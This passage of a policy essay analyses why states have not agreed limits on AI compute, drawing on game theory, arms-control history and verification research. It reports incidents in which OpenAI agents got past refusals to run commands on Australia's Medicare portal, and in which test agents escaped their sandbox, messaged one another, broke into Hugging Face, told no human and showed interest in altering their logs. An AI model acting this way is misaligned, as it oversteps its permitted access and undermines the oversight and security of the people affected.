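The portal refused some of the model's requests. According to OpenAI's later notice, the model then found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

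Australia learned of this slowly. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, while reviewing past agent runs after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and attributed the delay since August to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The notice went to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

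Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, announced the breach while attending the UN General Assembly in New York. He had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern", and he called the delay and the manner of the notice unacceptable. The government set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI-related cyber incidents and began a forensic investigation with help from the country's signals intelligence agency. It also asked whether OpenAI had broken the law, and whether the law was suited to AI that could act this way. The portal ran on an old system, and the minister responsible for it asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). By December the affair had strengthened the case within the government for an AI safety law in 2027.

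Ministers also played down the damage. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and described the agent's contacts with other Australian sites, including the health institute's, as entirely normal. The documents tabled in November cast doubt on that description because they record a failed attempt to access the institute's non-public data.

Very little of this response resembles balancing. Repairing a weak server and moving its data would help against any intruder, including an ordinary criminal. A new law might restrain AI companies in Australia, but it would not reduce American power or add to Australia's. Albanese took his complaint to a company, and none of the reported measures would limit compute. The closest thing to a response between states is the wider friction over technology rules. Cyprus Mail notes that Washington had already criticised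 Australia for measures such as its ban on social media for children under 16.

Distance cannot explain Australia's mild response, because the agent easily reached the portal from abroad. Australia had better reasons for restraint: the agent did little harm, OpenAI had not intended the attack, and the United States is Australia's main ally. The breach proves that software can enter a distant government's systems, but because of these facts we can't infer from it how Australia would respond to a damaging attack that a foreign government had ordered.

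Australia has acted firmly against Chinese power even though Beijing is about 9,000 kilometres from Canberra. In 2018 it effectively barred the Chinese company Huawei from supplying its 5G mobile networks. In 2021 it joined Britain and the United States in AUKUS, a security partnership under which it is to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Physical proximity helps to explain the submarines, since Chinese warships can come much closer than Beijing, as they did when they sailed around Australia in early 2025. But it does not explain the Huawei decision, because there Australia feared what a distant government might do through equipment inside Australia's own network.

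The breach suggests a different reason for a weak sense of threat. People can't react to an intrusion they haven't noticed, no matter how near or far away it started. A state can see an army massing at its border, but Australia's systems failed to detect the agent, and the government might never have known about it if OpenAI had not written.

### Why place still matters for chips

The factories that make the chips AI runs on are among the hardest parts of the industry to move. Taiwan, which produces most of the world's most advanced chips, is about 130 kilometres from the Chinese mainland at the narrowest point of the strait and roughly 10,400 kilometres from San Francisco. China's government claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force.

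In a war over Taiwan, China would fight close to home and lose little of its strength to distance. The United States would have to bring most of its strength across the Pacific, although bases in Japan and on Guam, which is about 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan, would shorten the journey. Boulding's formula therefore favours China even if the United States is stronger overall. Under Mearsheimer's argument, however, Taiwan has the advantage, because 130 kilometres of sea would make an invasion very difficult.

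The sea protects Taiwan from occupation much better than it protects the supply of chips. China could stop production without landing troops. Missiles could damage the factories, and a blockade could cut off the imported fuel that provides almost all of Taiwan's energy, as well as the chemicals and spare parts that chipmaking needs. Even if Taiwan were defended successfully, the rest of the world might go without new advanced chips for years.

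Finished chips are small, valuable and easy to send by air, so buyers don't need to live near a factory. They worry instead about whether the factory will still be working next year. The obvious precaution is to build others in safer places, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has begun producing advanced chips in Arizona. The US government can support such factories without any agreement with China. The danger to Taiwan could in principle give both governments a reason to protect the supply together, but so far it has mostly encouraged each to want its own supply.

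### How much distance explains

The United States and China, the two states whose agreement matters most, each treat the other's AI as a serious threat, even though their capitals are about 11,000 kilometres apart and the Pacific lies between them. Boulding's theory can still account for this, because American forces in Japan and the dispute over Taiwan bring the two militaries close together. But if the two powers are close enough to alarm each other, distance cannot be the reason they have no agreement on compute.

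During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union feared each other and negotiated despite the distance between them. Moscow is nearly 8,000 kilometres from Washington, but once missiles could cover that distance in about half an hour, each side feared a direct attack. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit some of those missiles.

Distance explains more about other countries, mostly because of threats from their neighbours. Poland worries about Russia, and Japan about China. Both want American protection, which gives them a strong reason not to quarrel with Washington over its chips. Levy and Thompson found the same motive among great powers that sided with the leading sea power to get help against a threatening land power. Governments in this position would probably want to stay on good terms with the United States even if its AI greatly alarmed them, because a nearby army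 matters more to them than how far away American data centres are.

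## Uncertainty and the choice to wait

A government can take advanced AI seriously and still not know how dangerous it will become. Limits on compute would immediately reduce its economic growth, military strength or lead over a rival, while the danger they guard against might never arrive. A government that expects to learn more, and to be able to act on what it learns, has a good reason to wait. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value", and it disappears if restraint becomes impossible in the meantime.

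### When waiting is rational

A small model with invented numbers makes the trade-off exact. In it, a government must either restrain AI now or wait a few years, after which it will know whether the threat is real. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, L the loss if a real threat goes unrestrained, c the cost of restraint, and q the chance that restraint is still possible after waiting.

Acting now costs c whether or not the threat is real. Waiting costs nothing if the threat turns out to be false. If it is real, the government pays c when restraint is still possible and loses L when it is not. Acting now is therefore better when

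c < p[qc + (1 − q)L]

Suppose that unrestrained AI has a probability p = 0.1 of causing a loss L = 100, and that restraint would prevent the loss at a cost c = 5. Never restraining AI would bring an expected loss of 10, twice the cost of restraint, so a government that had to choose once and for all would act. Waiting can be better if the government may learn of the danger in time to restrain AI later. Let q be the probability that it does, given that the danger is real. At q = 0.9, waiting has an expected cost of 0.1 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100) = 1.45, which is less than the 5 for acting now. At q = 0.4, the expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 100) = 6.2, so acting now is better. The two choices have equal expected costs when q is about 0.53.

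The value of q at which waiting and restraint are equally good depends heavily on p. Below p = 0.05, waiting is better at any q, because even the full expected loss is smaller than the cost of restraint. At p = 0.2 the government should wait only if q is above 0.79, and at p = 0.5 only if q is above 0.95.

The least realistic assumption is that a government that waits will learn whether the danger is real. If it has only an even chance of recognising a real danger in time, a q of 0.9 has the same effect as a q of 0.45, and acting now is the better choice. The model also assumes that a single government can secure restraint on its own. An American limit would not stop a Chinese project, so Washington could bear c and still suffer L, and the same is true of Beijing. Restraint may become gradually harder instead of suddenly impossible. Officials may care less about a loss that would come after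 they leave office than about one they would bear now.

Waiting also gives rivals time to act. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) fears that Beijing will see a growing American lead as a reason to act early, perhaps by asserting control over the Taiwan Strait and therefore over Taiwan's chip factories. The model does not include the possibility that war begins while both sides are waiting for better information.

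### How likely the danger is

Experts disagree about p enough to change whether it is better to act or wait. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in a tournament to estimate the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 12 per cent among AI specialists and about 2 per cent among superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting contests. With the values of L and c above, someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate should wait whatever q is, while someone who accepts the specialists' estimate should act unless q is above about 0.61. The two groups argued for months, but their estimates hardly converged.

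Specialists and superforecasters both expected slower progress than has occurred. The median specialist thought an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster thought 2035. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Governments have therefore had less time to learn by waiting than these forecasts would have led them to expect, though the error about speed doesn't prove that either group was wrong about danger.

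Recent predictions are just as far apart, though they concern different events and so can't be compared exactly. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Ferguson cites a forecast that AI able to work alone for weeks and solve new kinds of problems will arrive only around 2031. A government that believed Amodei would have almost no time to wait, while one that believed the forecast Ferguson cites could watch for several years before deciding.

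Some people deny that governments are putting anything off. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to reorganise their work around a new tool. They recommend making institutions more resilient to accidents and misuse, and oppose limits on who may develop AI because they think restrictions would concentrate power. If they are right, the sudden catastrophe that a compute cap is meant to prevent is unlikely, and the lack of a treaty is sensible policy.

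Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that many people in China regard American executives' warnings of extinction as self-serving and as an attempt to hold China back. Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown made that reading easy, because it also asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China. The state-run Global Times called it a Cold War playbook. But self-serving warnings can still be correct, and Chinese officials do not treat the danger as imaginary. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that a framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee lists AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. The framework is guidance without legal force, which is roughly what one would expect from a government that thinks the danger possible and has chosen to wait.

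### What leaders think restraint would cost

Trump's public statements are mostly about c. When reporters asked him in September about calls to slow AI development, he said that America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", the Los Angeles Times reported. By that reasoning, a slowdown risks defeat. Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 21 May he had postponed even a mild measure, an order that would have let developers submit advanced models for government review before release, because he did not want to get in the way of the American lead. Ferguson notes that the weaker order he signed on 2 June asks some companies to submit their models voluntarily 30 days before release.

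The Trump administration acknowledges the danger. Treasury Secretary Bessent has warned that somebody could use AI and biological data to produce something ten times worse than Covid. In the same conversation, he said that it would be "game over" if America did not win in AI. People who expect AI to be very powerful tend to raise their estimates of both L and c. In the model, this need not make them favor restraint more, because doubling both leaves the choice unchanged.

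Beijing has been less direct. When a reporter asked the foreign ministry about Amodei's essay, its spokesman replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. Zhao reads this as an objection to Amodei's framing, which leaves open what China thinks of any particular scheme for slowing down. Xi asked at Shenzhen for closer coordination on AI safety, but he has not publicly offered to limit China's AI development.

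A shared slowdown would also affect the two countries differently. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that Bessent doubted in May that the talks would be the same if China were as far ahead as America is. A freeze at current levels would preserve the American lead and require China to accept second place, perhaps permanently, while American controls continued to limit its chips. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in the Los Angeles Times what cooperation on safety would even look like from Beijing's side under those conditions.

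### Whether restraint will still be possible

The case for waiting is weakest if q is falling. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what could lower it. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI. He considers an agreement under which states ban training runs above a compute threshold and gather all large groups of chips in monitored facilities. He identifies fifteen ways this agreement could become unworkable, sorts them into four groups, and rates how far governments could undo each.

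| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance fails | | Existing chips spread beyond tracking; new production escapes tracking | Operators defeat the monitoring of chips |
| Training thresholds lose their force | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training compute | Developers train across many small sites; limits on research fail | |
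| Dangerous models exist | Someone develops one; someone releases one; one spreads by itself | | |
| Politics prevents restraint | | Society depends on AI; power shifts or war between states | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules |

Five of the fifteen items are in the first column, and none of them is political, whereas three of the four that Barnett thinks reversible are political. Governments that refuse inspections today could change their minds after an election or a scare, but by then the technical conditions for a workable agreement might no longer exist. A government that waits for the politics to improve is therefore betting that the technology will not advance too far in the meantime.

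Algorithmic progress is the clearest example. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a system needs 100,000 chips to train now, then after two years at the slower rate a developer could train its equal in the same time with about 11,000 chips, still a large data centre that inspectors could probably find. At the faster rate, about 28 chips would be enough. Depending on the rate, the option of governing compute could last for years or might be gone before diplomats had agreed on a text.

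Developing a dangerous model is hard to undo for another reason, which is that the trained model needs only a few chips to run. The weights of the leading openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A state could delete every copy it knew of and still be unable to prove that to a rival. Inspectors would then have to watch small groups of chips as well as large ones, a far bigger task than watching for training runs.

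Barnett defines a catastrophically dangerous model broadly, as one that causes enormous harm directly, one that could substantially help to build such a model, or one that somebody could modify to do either. Under this definition, an AI that automates AI research might count long before it could hurt anyone. Readers who prefer a narrower definition will think there is more time. The ratings are his own judgements, and he attaches no probabilities or dates to them.

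Barnett admits that nobody can see a clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows a model's abilities before developers train it. He concludes that governments should act early, which follows if one accepts that the danger is serious. But the same uncertainty complicates his case, because the point of no return could as easily be ten years away as one, and a government that already doubts the danger will not be alarmed that the timing is unknown.

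Barnett's practical proposals are easier to defend than his timetable. He wants governments to find out where AI chips are, develop ways of monitoring them, require developers to report dangerous capabilities, and exchange some of this information with rivals. He does not ask for a halt now. Suppose that in the model these steps cost 1 and raise q from 0.4 to 0.9. The total expected cost is then 1 + 1.45 = 2.45, against 5 for restraint now and 6.2 for waiting without preparing. Preparation can therefore be the best choice even for a government that does not want to slow AI today. Both powers would still have to accept it, and Barnett's recommendation to keep chip production concentrated would preserve the dependence that China is trying to escape.

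### Nuclear agreements before and after Cuba

International nuclear agreements began before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the Soviet Union placed nuclear missiles in Cuba and came close to war with the United States. They became much more frequent after it. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, had failed long before the crisis. Many people expect a frightening event to end the wait for governance of AI compute, and they usually cite the crisis as their precedent.

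| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1957 | The International Atomic Energy Agency comes into being, to promote and inspect civilian nuclear energy |
| November 1958 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspend tests while they negotiate a ban; Moscow resumes testing in September 1961 |
| December 1959 | Twelve states sign the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases and nuclear explosions there |
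| October 1962 | Cuban missile crisis |
| June 1963 | Washington and Moscow agree to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline" |
| August 1963 | The three powers sign a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water |
| January 1967 | The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit |
| February 1967 | Latin American states agree to keep their region free of nuclear weapons |
| July 1968 | The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opens for signature |
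| March 1970 | That treaty enters into force |

The Cuban missile crisis is the most likely cause of the hotline between Washington and Moscow. In October 1962, urgent messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate. Eight months later, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link to reduce that delay. People had suggested one before, but both leaders learned firsthand during the crisis why they needed it.

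The evidence on the test ban is mixed. Negotiations had begun in 1958, largely because radioactive fallout from tests had alarmed the public, and had stalled over how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow on its territory. The 1963 treaty avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests, the hardest kind to detect from abroad. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis probably made both leaders more willing to accept a partial ban. But Khrushchev was also breaking with China and had his own reasons for wanting better relations with the West. We can't tell from the order of events how much each motive contributed.

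The Cuban missile crisis has an even weaker link to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, so both superpowers would have wanted to stop others from following even without the crisis.

None of these agreements capped the American or Soviet arsenal, and the Soviet Union built missiles faster after the crisis than before it. Limits on missiles came only in 1972. Ferguson says the delay came from Moscow's unwillingness to discuss limits until it had caught up. This fits the dates better than the idea that governments were waiting for a big enough fright, because the limits came ten years after the crisis but just after the two sides reached rough equality.

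Ferguson thinks China should negotiate while it is behind, because it is vulnerable to an American attack until it catches up. This may be sound advice, but the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1962, and its leaders decided to arm first and negotiate later. His account of that history gives no reason to think Beijing will choose differently.

### The Hugging Face breach

The nearest thing to such a shock in AI came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well about 1,200 AI agents could exploit real software flaws. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* describes what happened, drawing on the published investigations. Some of the tasks were practically impossible, and the agents looked for ways round them. They escaped from OpenAI's closed environment, left one another messages, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a leading platform for sharing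 AI models. No agent alerted a human, and at least a fifth showed an interest in altering the records of what they had done.

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, having missed an earlier warning. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, its agents took over two Hugging Face accounts and began sending odd files to Hugging Face's servers on 13 May, but an outside researcher discovered this only months later.

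The breach did not prompt the United States and China to plan talks about AI, although their officials agreed on a dialogue two months after its disclosure. Bessent had announced on 14 May, during the Beijing summit, that the two countries would start talking about AI. The agents had begun probing Hugging Face the day before, but OpenAI itself had not noticed, so the probing cannot have influenced him.

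The breach may have changed what the talks were about. In May, Bessent said his aim was to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. By September he was also naming uncontrollable agents as a shared concern, according to The Indian Express, and Washington had proposed its notification system. One would expect this shift if the breach had mattered, but the evidence is circumstantial because no published record shows when or why American officials first considered such a system.

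The Medicare breach, disclosed the week Xi visited Washington, gave the proposal another justification. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, asked Channel 4 News what would happen if an American agent hacked a Chinese website next. Each government would need some way to persuade the other that the agent had acted without orders. As with the hotline, communication was the easiest thing to agree on because neither side had to give up any capability.

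Chinese reactions suggest why the breach did not lead to further action. State-run accounts on the social network Weibo promoted the news that OpenAI had lost control of its model and that Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese one for help. Hugging Face had used the Chinese model to study the attack after American models refused to process the details. A newspaper belonging to China's science ministry covered the breach in sober technical terms, and on 1 September the internet regulator called for vigilance about models that bypass their confinement. ChinaTalk still concluded that Beijing "isn't feeling urgent quite yet". An accident between two American companies could persuade Chinese officials that AI is dangerous, but also that the danger is mainly an American failing and does not require China to restrain itself.

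During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev each believed that they might be at war within days, and each had something to withdraw. In July 2026 neither government was under attack and neither had to back down. A worse accident might frighten both of them, but Barnett's analysis gives a reason not to count on their learning from one. The Soviet Union could ship its missiles home from Cuba, but governments could not recall a dangerous AI model that had copied itself to computers in many countries. The accident that convinced them to act might therefore also make restraint impossible.

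## Why rivals find it hard to agree on limits

A frightening accident might convince the United States and China that they need limits on compute, but they would still have to agree on the terms and trust each other to keep them. Political scientists have studied why such attempts fail, mostly with nuclear and conventional weapons, but they disagree about the main cause and so about what would help. Better inspections are the obvious remedy for mistrust, but they could prolong a dispute over terms, because each side bargains harder over a deal it expects to last.

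### Racing, restraint and trust

A government that builds data centres for its own protection gives its rival a reason to build more, and both may end up less safe. The American political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He thought it most dangerous when attack is easier than defence and outsiders cannot tell whether a weapon is for attack or defence. Compute meets the second condition, since a country can use the same chips to look for flaws in its own software or in its rival's.

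Whether two states can escape the security dilemma depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. Suppose that countries A and B must each either limit their compute or build freely, and that each scores its best outcome 4 and its worst 1. In a prisoner's dilemma the scores, with A's first, are:

| | B limits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A scores higher by building, whether or not B builds, and the same is true of B. Both therefore build and score 2, although each would score 3 if neither built.

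A stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, and who may each desert to chase a hare. Here each country likes mutual restraint better than being the only one to build:

| | B limits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's best reply is now to copy B. If both limit their compute, the limits can last because neither side gains by breaking them, but either side may refuse to start for fear that the other won't follow. With these scores, A should limit its compute only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

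*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. It starts from the assumptions of people who want America to race: that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. On those assumptions, a rival might attack the project before it is finished, as Hendrycks and colleagues also expect. To outrun every competitor, the system would also have to improve extremely fast, and its developers would find it hardest to control during that period. Even if they did control it, the few people in charge would gain the same advantage over their own country's institutions as over foreign armies. A government that believed all this would prefer that nobody built a superintelligence.

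One example shows how much depends on trust. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, it will build. Verification that lowered the second risk below 10 per cent would reverse that decision without changing what either government wants.

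Katzke and Futerman add that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. If the column player's number is read first, the payoffs in their table are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But the 0 seems too high, because a state that restrained itself alone would be at the mercy of a rival with a decisive advantage. If that outcome scores −50, the state needs to be 86 per cent confident that its rival will hold back. If a mutual race is nearly as bad, at −40, the figure falls to 56 per cent. Their conclusion therefore depends on leaders believing that racing is about as dangerous as losing.

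American leaders do not publicly describe shared restraint as the best outcome. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" ranks victory above it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A government that is ahead may even prefer a race to any agreement it could get, which game theorists call deadlock. Trust would not help in that case, because the government would choose to race even if it expected its rival to keep the agreement.

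Some scholars doubt that winning the AI race would bring a decisive advantage. James Fearon, an American political scientist, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI is unlikely to make a disarming nuclear strike reliable, because the attacker could not rehearse it and the defender could use decoys or other means of delivery. If he is right, losing the race would be less terrible, and the case for racing would disappear, along with much of the case for a special agreement on superintelligence. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that a government could still attack if it wrongly believed such a strike would work.

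### Why a lasting deal is worth holding out for

Many scholars hoped that repetition would solve the prisoner's dilemma. In the scores above, a country that cheats gains one point this year, taking 4 instead of 3. It then loses one point in every later year, once its rival starts building too. Cheating is a bad bargain unless the government cares less than half as much about each year as about the one before. (This reasoning fails if a single successful cheat would leave the rival unable to retaliate, which is what people fear from superintelligence.)

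Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that the concern for the future that helps states keep an agreement can also make it harder to reach one. States usually prefer different versions of an agreement. The longer they expect it to last, the more favorable terms are worth to each side, and the longer each will hold out for them.

In his model two states face two possible deals. Both would rather have either deal than none, but each prefers a different one and waits for the other to give in. Let x and y be the first state's yearly benefit from its preferred deal and from the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second state gets 1 − x or 1 − y. Let c₁ and c₂ be what each loses per year without an agreement, and r the yearly rate at which leaders discount the future. If neither gives in at once, the expected wait in years is

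T = (x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Imagine that the United States has five times as much compute as China. One possible deal freezes both stocks and so preserves the American lead. The other sets an equal ceiling and lets China build up to it. With invented values for the rest, the formula gives these waits:

| Discount rate | Yearly cost of no deal, to each side | Gap between the deals (x − y) | Expected wait |
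|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 1 year |
| 10% | 1 | 0.5 | 2 years |

Patient governments wait longest to agree, because they care less about a year's delay and more about permanent terms. They settle sooner if the race is costing them a lot, or if the deals on offer differ less. For example, a proposal that let China reach half the American level might reduce the difference.

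The model is deliberately crude. It also has solutions in which one side is likely to concede immediately, and Fearon admits that bargaining theory is inconclusive when states can offer any compromise they like. Even then, delay can occur if neither side knows how badly the other needs a deal, since a state can show that it is in no hurry by waiting.

Fearon finds this reasoning in a memo that John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote in June 1955. Dulles expected the arms race to exhaust the Soviet economy first, and called America's greater military potential a bargaining power "which should not be cheaply relinquished". American officials could make the same argument about chips today. Chinese officials could reply that their country's factories are catching up, so a freeze in five years would be fairer than one now. They cannot both be right about the trend, but both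 have a reason to wait until it becomes clear.

A shorter agreement would lower the stakes. In Fearon's model, states settle sooner when they have less time to enjoy the gains, and a two-year cap would preserve the American lead for only two years. Better algorithms also lower the stakes, because they make any fixed cap less restrictive each year. Credible deadlines can help too. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. But if China expected superintelligence to arrive within the two years, it would still consider the cap a large concession.

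Fearon's theory also gives a reason to doubt that haggling over terms is the main problem at present. He expects serious bargaining only when both sides think they could enforce the result. Otherwise he expects vague commitments, discussions about monitoring, or nothing. The 2026 talks look like the second case. Neither government has publicly proposed a specific number of chips, so the difficulty seems to arise before bargaining over terms, either from doubts about enforcement or from a lack of interest.

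### What inspectors would see

Soviet leaders refused for decades to let American inspectors onto their territory because they expected the inspectors to spy. Fearon relates that when the American diplomat Averell Harriman assured Nikita Khrushchev that they would not, Khrushchev compared them to a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese: "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese."

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states often refuse arms control because they fear what inspection would reveal. On this account, the risk of secret cheating is not enough to prevent an agreement, because a state can prove its honesty by opening its territory to inspectors. But sometimes any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating would also reveal so much about a state's forces that the other side would gain by breaking the agreement and attacking.

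A simplified example shows how rivals can fail to agree on limits for data centres. Suppose that a state gains 3 from cheating if it goes undetected and loses 2 if the other side finds out. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 60 per cent. Satellites and spies alone provide a 20 per cent chance, and every tenth of the state's data centres that inspectors can enter adds 5 percentage points, so inspectors need access to 80 per cent of the centres. But inspectors also learn about weapons research and security weaknesses, and if more than half the centres are open, this harm outweighs the agreement's value to the state. The state will therefore refuse the level of access needed to deter cheating.

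| Change in monitoring | Least access needed | Most access accepted | Room for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | None |
| Satellites and spies detect 45% of cheating, not 20% | 30% | 50% | 30–50% |
| Inspectors learn half as many unrelated secrets | 80% | 100% | 80–100% |
| Each visit detects twice as much cheating and exposes twice as many secrets | 40% | 25% | None |

More thorough inspection helps the two sides only if it exposes cheating faster than it exposes secrets. Monitoring from a distance helps, as do instruments that measure little besides compliance. In the 1960s, for example, reconnaissance satellites let each superpower count the other's missile launchers without entering its territory, and Fearon thinks this helped make the missile limits of 1972 possible.

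Coe and Vaynman support their theory with three contests that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had no banned weapons left to hide, because Saddam Hussein thought the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections France wanted for a general arms limit because it feared they would reveal British weaknesses. The powers did limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

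The 1950s are hard to square with this account. Several historians believe that American officials would have preferred an arms race to any agreement Moscow was likely to accept, however good the inspections. Dulles supported mutual inspection flights in 1955 largely to relieve public pressure for disarmament. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government seeking superiority should prefer to get it by agreement, which costs less than an arms race. But the other side would have to accept inferiority in writing, so the two sides would still disagree over terms.

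How much a country must reveal under a compute agreement depends on what the agreement limits. Inspectors who only count chips learn how much computing capacity the country has. If they have to check what the chips are computing, they come much closer to trade secrets, military programmes and the models themselves. A cap on chip numbers should therefore be easier to accept than a ban on particular uses, as long as each side believes the other has declared all its data centres.

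Hostile states can still agree on limits. States have concluded arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to War on the Rocks. Vaynman has since argued that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can create an opening for agreement by making adversaries less certain about the future, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

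### When civilian and military uses look alike

Some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 technologies that modern states have used to arm themselves. They asked how deeply each is integrated into the armed forces and the economy, and how easily an outsider can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, which depends on its physical form, how firms develop it, where its owners deploy it and how quickly they can convert it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they will see more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is deeply integrated.

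| | Narrow range of uses | Used throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Military uses easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles: few technical barriers to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection |
| Military uses hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

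Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone". They classify the technologies by judgement and do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome. But the nuclear case suggests that it matters. A reactor can serve a power station or a weapons programme, yet states have let inspectors into reactors because a visit reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces.

In their own chapter of the 2025 volume, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and reject proposals to copy the nuclear inspectorate. Checking a general-purpose AI model would probably mean disclosing its algorithms and training data, and a company can quickly convert a civilian system to military use. They propose instead an "AI cartel", in which the leading states and companies would make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it separate hardware or an embedded digital mark. This would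 make later agreements easier, but it would not limit anyone's compute. They also say the cartel could work only if being first brought no overwhelming advantage, because a government that believed in such an advantage would have too much to gain by cheating.

Katzke and Futerman apply the same two tests to superintelligence and reach a more hopeful conclusion. They agree that a treaty on AI in general would fail, but they argue that a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which are hard to hide, and that no economy depends on superintelligence yet because nobody has built it. They acknowledge that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips.

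Outsiders can see a very large data centre, but not what it is computing. This makes limits on particular uses of AI hard to verify, and it also weakens deterrence by sabotage. A cap on the total number of chips would avoid the problem, because inspectors would count every chip whatever its purpose, but it would restrict banks and hospitals along with armies. Governments can either limit only certain uses of AI, which requires intrusive inspection, or limit them all and give up some of the economic benefit.

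Political institutions can also blur the line between civilian and military uses. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that a country's intentions are harder for foreigners to read when its private firms are subordinate to the state, or when its civilian and military industries are closely connected. He traces both tendencies in China. From the 1990s, Washington generally allowed sales of dual-use goods to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen its army. As American officials lost confidence that they could tell civilian buyers from military ones, they moved towards restricting the whole country, including through the chip controls of October 2022.

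Kot studies a single case and warns that it may exaggerate the contrast between Chinese state capitalism and American free enterprise. That warning is fair, because Beijing can make a similar argument about American firms such as Anthropic, which announced in 2024 that it had deployed a model in a top-secret environment to help a nuclear weapons agency assess risks. Kot still explains how a security dilemma can worsen without any change in the chips. When Beijing brings companies closer to the army, Washington treats more civilian purchases as military ones and restricts them, which gives Beijing another reason to organise its industry around national security.

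### The Baruch Plan

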